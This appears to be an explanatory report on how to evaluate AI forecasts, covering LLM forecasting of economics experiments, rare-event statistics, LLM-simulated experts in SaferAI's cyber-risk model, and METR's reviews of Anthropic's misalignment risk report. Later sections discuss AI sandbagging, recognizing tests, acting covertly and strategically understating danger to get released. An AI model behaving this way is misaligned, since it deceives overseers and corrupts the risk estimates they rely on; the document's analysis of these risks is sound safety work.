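In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested LLMs on questions that have no market price. Economists often register a plan before running an experiment, such as a trial of whether tutoring raises test scores. Vivalt gave these plans to LLMs without web access and asked them to forecast the size of each effect and give a range with an 80 percent chance of containing the result.

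The newest LLM in the study, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers released after its training data ended. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the outcome, so for test scores with a standard deviation of 100 points, an error of 0.053 is 5.3 points.

| Forecast | Median error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
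| No effect | Not reported | 0.040 |

The squared error was 39 percent lower than that of the better simple rule. The LLMs' uncertainty estimates were also useful. For five of the six LLMs, 75 to 83 percent of results fell inside the 80 percent ranges, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

Very poor forecasts for a few papers account for much of the average squared error, which matters to anyone more worried about large mistakes than typical ones. The study has no human expert forecasts on the same questions. Of 14,103 questions written from the plans, only 1,459 had a published result that matched closely enough to use. The LLMs tended to forecast better when the plan was longer, so their forecasts for experiments with sketchy plans may be less accurate than these figures.

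### Answers that leak into the test

A good score is weak evidence of forecasting skill if the forecaster had access to the answers. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The material supplied with a question may contain later information, such as a web page updated after the forecast date, or the LLM's training data may include the outcome. Li and colleagues found that telling an LLM to ignore what it learned does not solve this second problem. Live tests largely avoid the problem because, as Epoch AI notes of ForecastBench, nobody knows the outcomes yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that several papers claiming that LLMs beat superforecasters rely on backtests, which use questions about past events.

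Results often become public before a paper is released, so Vivalt could not rely on release dates alone. Some results had appeared in seminar abstracts, presentation slides or a program report, and one author had apparently described a finding to the press. Vivalt excluded any paper with a possible early disclosure and asked the LLMs to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the remaining papers but recognized some from the excluded ones, which suggests that the question could detect at least some leaks. The LLMs' forecasts still beat the average of the other papers' results when Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the LLMs had forecast best.

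An insurer would find it hard to run a clean backtest of an LLM, because the outcomes may be in its training data. Suppose the insurer gives the LLM data from 1990 and asks it to price long-term care insurance. The training data probably includes the fact that only about 1 percent of policyholders dropped their policies each year, so the LLM might choose a low lapse rate and appear to have foresight. Hiding the insurer's name would not help, because lapse rates were low across the industry. The insurer could limit the test to claims that developed after the training data ended, but then it would have to wait for them.

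### Waiting for the outcome

Scores can replace inspection only under four conditions:

1. Outcomes arrive in time to act on them.
2. There are enough outcomes to separate skill from luck.
3. The future resembles the test period.
4. The forecast does not change the outcome.

Daily weather forecasts come close to meeting all four conditions. A service that predicts tomorrow's temperature in 100 cities collects 36,500 outcomes a year, so a fault that affects ordinary days will show up within weeks.

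An insurer makes a few reserve estimates a year, and some liability claims take more than fifteen years to settle. By the time the insurer knows whether an estimate was right, the vendor will probably have replaced the LLM behind it many times. The insurer can check part of the reserve sooner by comparing next year's payments with what the growth factors implied. But this comparison does not test the tail factor, which covers much later payments. In the reserve example, the 3 million difference between tail factors of 1.05 and 1.10 might not show up for a decade or more.

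The benchmarks mostly use questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus drew its spring 2026 questions from events that would be settled between January and May. Success on such questions is much stronger evidence about forecasts over months than about forecasts over decades.

### How many years a rare event takes

Telling two good forecasters apart takes many outcomes, even for ordinary events. In spring 2026, after 99 shared questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.9 to 2.4, so either team could have been better.

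Rare events are much harder. Suppose a model puts the annual probability of a disaster at p. If the model is right and the years are independent, the chance of n years without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject the model at the 5 percent level because nothing has happened, this chance must be no higher than 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Annual probability | Years without an event needed to reject it |
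|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% (the 1-in-200 standard in European insurance capital rules) | 598 |

These figures are for a model that overstates the risk. A model that understates it is more dangerous to an insurer. If a model puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.5 percent and the true chance is 2 percent, the first disaster will take 50 years on average. One disaster in 30 years would not refute the model, because the chance of at least one is 14 percent even if the model is right. Two or more would be strong evidence against the model, because the chance of that is only 1 percent if it is right, but the first disaster might already have bankrupted the insurer.

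The Brier score barely changes when a forecast understates a rare risk. If the true probability is 2 percent, forecasting 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent raises the expected score only from 0.0196 to 0.0198.

A supervisor could try to collect outcomes faster by pooling the results of 60 insurers over ten years, which gives 600 insurer-years. This works for unrelated accidents, such as factory fires. But a financial crash or a major storm hits many insurers at once, so for those events the 600 insurer-years may contain little more information than ten years of one insurer's results.

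### A false assumption that has not yet mattered

A false assumption can improve a forecaster's score as long as nothing contradicts it. Suppose two models forecast whether house prices will crash next year. One assumes that prices never fall and always gives 0 percent. The other gives 5 percent, which is correct. In each year without a crash, the first has a perfect Brier score of 0 and the second scores 0.0025. The chance of ten years without a crash is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. So after a decade, the first model will probably have a perfect record and rank above the correct one.

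LLM forecasters can have similar assumptions. Metaculus prompts its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions, but scores from a quiet year cannot show how much it would hurt accuracy in a turbulent one. Anyone can read this assumption in the prompt, but a reviewer might not know about it if the LLM had learned it in training.

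The test questions may also differ from those the user cares about. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) warns that the usual test sets, which mix unrelated questions, leave out the data and tools that specialist forecasters use, and so may overstate how ready LLMs are for use. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which LLMs became steadily less accurate the further events were beyond their training data, even when they could look up news.

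In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) adds that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Insurers often need conditional forecasts, such as whether settling claims sooner would reduce their cost. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI systems handle these questions, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see how the outcome differs.

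Forecasters' past skill has been a poor guide to how well they predict AI progress. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI solved one. This case proves little alone, since events with a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

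### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of rain does not affect the rain, but people often act on forecasts of human affairs. Suppose an AI system correctly gives each of several weak banks a 60 percent chance of failing if nobody intervenes. The supervisor steps in, and the chance falls to 10 percent. The forecasts then have an expected Brier score of

0.1 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.9 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.34

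This score is worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50 percent. A system that gave every bank a 10 percent chance of failing would score 0.09, even though a supervisor who trusted it might have let most of the banks fail.

A forecast can also help make itself true. If depositors read that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Insurance reserves could have a similar but milder effect. Claims staff who know that the insurer has set aside 26 million instead of 23 million may settle a little more generously, which would make the higher reserve look more accurate than it was.

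People who make forecasts can also deliberately make them come true. Harford quotes Carissa Véliz, who has written a book on prediction and power and argues that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to make them be there. Harford therefore finds it unsettling that very powerful companies control forecasting systems. Xu and colleagues list the feedback between forecasts and outcomes as an unsolved research problem.

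If a warning prompts action that prevents a banking crisis, it can later look like a false alarm. Supervisors cannot rerun events to see what would have happened without the forecast, but they can at least record what action followed each forecast so that later analysts can take it into account.

### Where scoring can replace inspection

The four conditions give different answers for different forecasts.

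| Forecast | Outcomes in time? | Enough outcomes? | Future like the test period? | Unaffected by the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's temperature | Yes | Yes | Usually, except for extremes | Yes |
| Number of small car insurance claims next month | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| Result of a registered economics experiment | Often within a few years | Hundreds | For similar experiments | Probably |
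| Liability reserve | No | Few | Uncertain | Partly |
| Loss in a 1-in-200 year | No | No | Uncertain | Partly |

For everyday temperatures and small car insurance claims, a long record of live forecasts is better evidence than any explanation of how the model works, and an insurer could reasonably use an LLM that nobody understands. For economics experiments, the record justifies using an LLM's forecast as a first guess when no trial exists. For liability reserves and extreme losses, scores can reveal a bad forecaster but cannot show that a good one's assumptions are sound, so someone still has to inspect those assumptions.

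Even a long record of accurate forecasts can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have scored well on predicting cost, but cost was a poor stand-in for patients' need for care.

Relying on scores alone may also make people less able to inspect forecasts. Harford compares an AI forecast to an essay written by an LLM, because the person who requests it misses the thinking involved in producing it. An actuary who had only read scores and never worked out a reserve would be poorly prepared to question a tail factor.

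An insurer can still score the near-term part of a slow forecast. It could ask the AI analyst to predict next year's medical costs, the number of claims that will close and the average payment, using the same assumptions as the reserve. Poor scores would be an early reason to doubt the reserve, while good scores would let the actuary spend less time on the near future and more on the tail factor, which can't be checked against outcomes for years.

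## Estimates of danger from AI, made partly by AI

Analysts who estimate how much harm advanced AI could cause have even fewer outcomes to learn from than an actuary choosing a tail factor. The worst events they consider have never happened, and the AI systems change every few months. AI developers have mostly measured whether a system is capable of dangerous things, which is easier than estimating risk, and they add safeguards if it passes a set threshold. This makes capability a proxy for risk, much as cost was a proxy for need in the hospital algorithm. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to estimate the risk itself with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code does not define those methods.

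SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, published one such method in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to criminals and governments that use AI in cyberattacks.

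### The method in six steps

1. **Choose scenarios.** Types of attacker, target and attack combine into hundreds of possibilities. The researchers kept nine that were realistic and that they expected AI to affect.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success.
3. **Estimate a baseline without AI.** The researchers used incident reports and statistics, and an expert reviewed each baseline.
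4. **Choose evidence of what AI can do.** They used two benchmarks of security tasks and ranked the tasks by difficulty.
5. **Estimate the added risk.** Experts judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws random values for all the factors many times, which produces a distribution of annual losses.

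The calculation behind the last step is

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances for each step of an attack. Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes to them compound. If AI raised each of the four factors by 25 percent, the expected loss would rise by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.44.

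The researchers disclose many simplifications. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not improve their defenses in response, both of which push the estimates up. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which pushes the estimates down. The model does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although more people would probably try an attack that had become easier.

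All nine scenarios assume that benchmark scores accurately measure what an AI system can do, much as both of the bank's mortgage models depended on house prices. If testers failed to bring out a system's full abilities, or if the system deliberately did badly (known as sandbagging), every estimate would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other parameter if added to the model.

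### One parameter, from evidence to estimate

In one scenario, a criminal group attacks small companies and demands a ransom. The experts' briefing gave baseline figures of 30 percent for the share of victims who pay and $550,000 for the amount they pay. The experts then estimated the ransom at each of five levels of AI capability, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They discussed their answers as a group and revised them separately, a procedure known as a Delphi study.

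The researchers fitted a curve to each expert's answers. For amounts of money, the mean of this curve is

Mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the ends of the fitted range and m is the best guess. Suppose an expert's best guess is $600,000 and the fitted range runs from $400,000 to $1.4 million. The mean is then $700,000, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends further upward. In each run of the simulation, the computer picks one expert, draws a ransom and all the other factors from that expert's curves, and multiplies them.

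Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated this exercise with LLMs playing the experts. (Mario Fritz also worked on the cyberattack study.) One panel consisted of five simulated experts run on GPT-5.1, and the other of five run on Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels gave ransoms below the baseline, even though the question was how much AI would help the attackers. The LLMs' written reasoning revealed why. Four of the five experts in each panel had multiplied the two baseline figures:

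0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

This is the average ransom over all successful attacks, including those where the victim refuses to pay. The human experts had estimated the amount paid by victims who do pay. The question was ambiguous, and either quantity could be useful, but a risk model that then applied the payment rate to this average would count that rate twice and produce $49,500.

Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to state which amount they wanted. GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median at every level. Opus 4.1's estimates were close to the median at the lowest level but 1.7 times as high at the top level. The written reasoning was useful because it suggested a cause the researchers could test. Someone who saw only the final distribution of losses would have had no reason to suspect a misread question about ransoms.

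### Thousands of values from simulated experts

SaferAI's researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the added risk, and nine accepted. Those nine covered only one of the nine scenarios, which required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. All nine scenarios together required thousands of estimates. For the other eight, the researchers got estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 by giving it descriptions of five different experts, including their backgrounds and ways of working.

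They also ran the simulated experts on the ransom scenario to compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The LLM's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. For example, halving the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage would reduce the expected loss to one eighth. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the LLM's.

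The human experts were not necessarily right. One of them gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. But the LLM also made a less human mistake. It sometimes estimated a lower risk from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense because, according to the prompt, such a system could also solve all the easier ones.

The width of the LLM's ranges created another problem. In two of the nine scenarios, access to the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm. The LLM's output attributed this to AI tools misleading attackers or slowing them down, which is possible. Murray and colleagues also found an arithmetic cause: narrowing a range can lower its mean even if the best guess stays the same. Suppose the baseline for some damage runs from $100,000 to $1.2 million, with a best guess of $200,000 and a mean of $350,000.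 If the LLM keeps that best guess but gives a range of $150,000 to $250,000, the mean falls to $200,000, a 43 percent drop in estimated harm.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as finding the steps where AI helps an attacker most.

### One reviewer and three false values

A single cybersecurity expert checked all of the LLM's estimates of added risk for implausible values. This could catch absurd numbers but not plausible ones that were wrong, and another expert might have objected to different values. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of human experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same questions. GPT-5.1 differed from one panel by only 5.0 points, so it differed from the other by at least 11.6. An LLM's agreement with human experts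 therefore depends on which experts the researchers recruit.

The researchers also tested whether their review process worked. They falsified three of the 12 baseline probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons for those three, and gave the scenario to one expert.

| Original best guess | False best guess | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
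| 70% | 90% | A little high |
| 90% | 25% | This step would not be much of an obstacle to the attacker |

The reviewer objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that "the process works as planned." Three values are weak evidence for that conclusion, because by the formula used earlier for planted errors, catching all three is consistent with missing up to 63 percent of such errors. The researchers had also told the reviewer that some values might be false, a warning reviewers do not normally get. The published log covers only the three false values, and catching them would mean less if the reviewer also objected to many of the nine genuine ones.

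The test does support looking at each value separately. Together, the three false values would have multiplied the overall chance of success by

(85 / 50) × (90 / 70) × (25 / 90) = 0.61

Two errors in one direction would have partly offset a large error in the other, so a reviewer who checked only the total might have accepted it. But the test provides little evidence about the LLM's estimates, because people had prepared all 12 baseline values, and a reviewer with thousands of values to check cannot give each one as much attention.

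### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the chance that an attacker with a given AI system will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested LLM-simulated experts on a similar question with a known answer. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark, showed the LLMs the other agents' scores and asked them to estimate the hidden one. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the mean of the other scores as the estimate gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

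The LLMs were evidently good at predicting benchmark scores from similar scores. In the risk model, however, they have to predict real damage from benchmark scores, which this test does not cover. The simulated experts were also overconfident. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Five simulated experts also amount to far fewer than five separate opinions. When Lorenz and Fritz ran different expert descriptions on the same LLM, the first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points, compared with 4.8 points when they ran the same description on different LLMs. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's views, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. As with repeated AI analyses, close agreement among runs of one LLM is weak evidence, and disagreement between LLMs is a better guide to uncertainty.

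### The circularity objection

An LLM that estimates the danger from AI resembles the systems it is assessing. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, raise this as a problem of circularity. An LLM's estimates reflect its training data and may share the blind spots of similar systems. As AI systems become more capable and better at recognizing evaluations, they might also estimate strategically, for instance by understating the danger so that their developer releases them.

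The cyberattack study contains a clear example of the resemblance. The researchers defined current AI capability by the best available score on each of two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the LLM that supplied the estimates, had the best score on one of them, so the researchers were in effect asking it how much damage criminals could do with a system as capable as itself.

There is no sign so far that LLMs consistently play down the risk. Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates than the human experts, but in the study with two human panels, Opus 4.1 gave higher ones. The ambiguous ransom question also shows that low estimates can have causes other than bias. Newer LLMs might behave differently, though. A tester could look for bias by asking about the same system under different names, as Yang did with alcohol and vaccines.

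Jackson and colleagues do not think circularity rules out such estimates. Few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to make the estimates themselves, and gathering human estimates is slow and expensive. Some studies have also found that LLM estimates correlate closely with human ones or with known answers. Jackson and colleagues therefore want researchers to combine LLM estimates with human oversight and other methods, and to validate them much more rigorously. Three of the paper's authors, including Malcolm Murray, also helped develop SaferAI's method, so they are not neutral about its future. Still, their argument is reasonable if the alternative is no estimate at all, though it is weaker if an LLM's figure would replace an admission that nobody knows.

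Testing the estimates against evidence from outside the model would be the best answer to the objection, because a wrong prediction counts against an estimate whether a person or an AI made it. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before controlled trials of how much AI helps people with security tasks. One of their risk models also predicts that once AI can solve every task in one of the benchmarks, ransomware attacks per attacker will rise enough that security companies should notice. Even then, the cause would be hard to identify, because AI systems, attackers and defenses all change at the same time. Catastrophes are too rare for even this kind of check.

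### Anthropic's rating of its own systems

AI developers also publish risk judgments in words. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude LLMs, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" for its systems as of mid-July. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend. Its February rating was "very low," and Anthropic thought the evidence could still support that rating.

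Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument for a "low" estimate of risk into eight claims. Among them are that the systems are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. This last claim depends partly on monitoring how the systems behave inside the company. The report also discloses ways the argument could fail. For example, the systems might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, or might recognize more often that they are being tested.

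### The same conclusion on different grounds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the systems were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

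An invented example shows why the grounds matter. Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system that is capable of causing one, is misaligned and gets past the safeguards:

| | Capable | Misaligned, if capable | Gets past safeguards, if both | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor who trusts training and safeguards | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Assessor who trusts limited capability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |

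Both assessors would call the current risk low. If the next system is certainly capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the first assessor's estimate rises to 0.2 percent and the second's to 10 percent. Someone who knew only that both had rated the risk low would not expect such a large gap. A rating based on limited capability needs a new review whenever capability improves, which happens often in AI.

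### Evidence that the public could not see

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Because of these examples, the reviewers believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report therefore had a more favorable picture of monitoring, which is one of the safeguards behind the rating. They can learn from the review that the missing examples point toward higher risk, but they cannot judge how serious the examples are.

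Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they saw no evidence beyond the internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its feedback. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

This kind of review falls short of effective challenge because the reviewers had the skill to criticize the rating but no power to change it. Florida's inspectors, by contrast, can keep a hurricane model out of the market. Outside criticism can still have some effect. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research and development and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a rating of "very low." METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the same lines.

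METR had much more access when it reviewed the August version of that section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but METR thought it plausible that the systems had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Comparing only the two risk ratings would miss this difference, which matters because such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

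Greater access came with more secrecy. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a related study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that another expert might plausibly have interpreted much of this evidence differently. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kinds of evidence they are missing.

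Anthropic's August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, which covers the Claude family of AI systems. Claude might find gaps in the argument, and people can check any it points out. If it finds none, that is weak support for the rating, because a misaligned system could have reasons to approve it.
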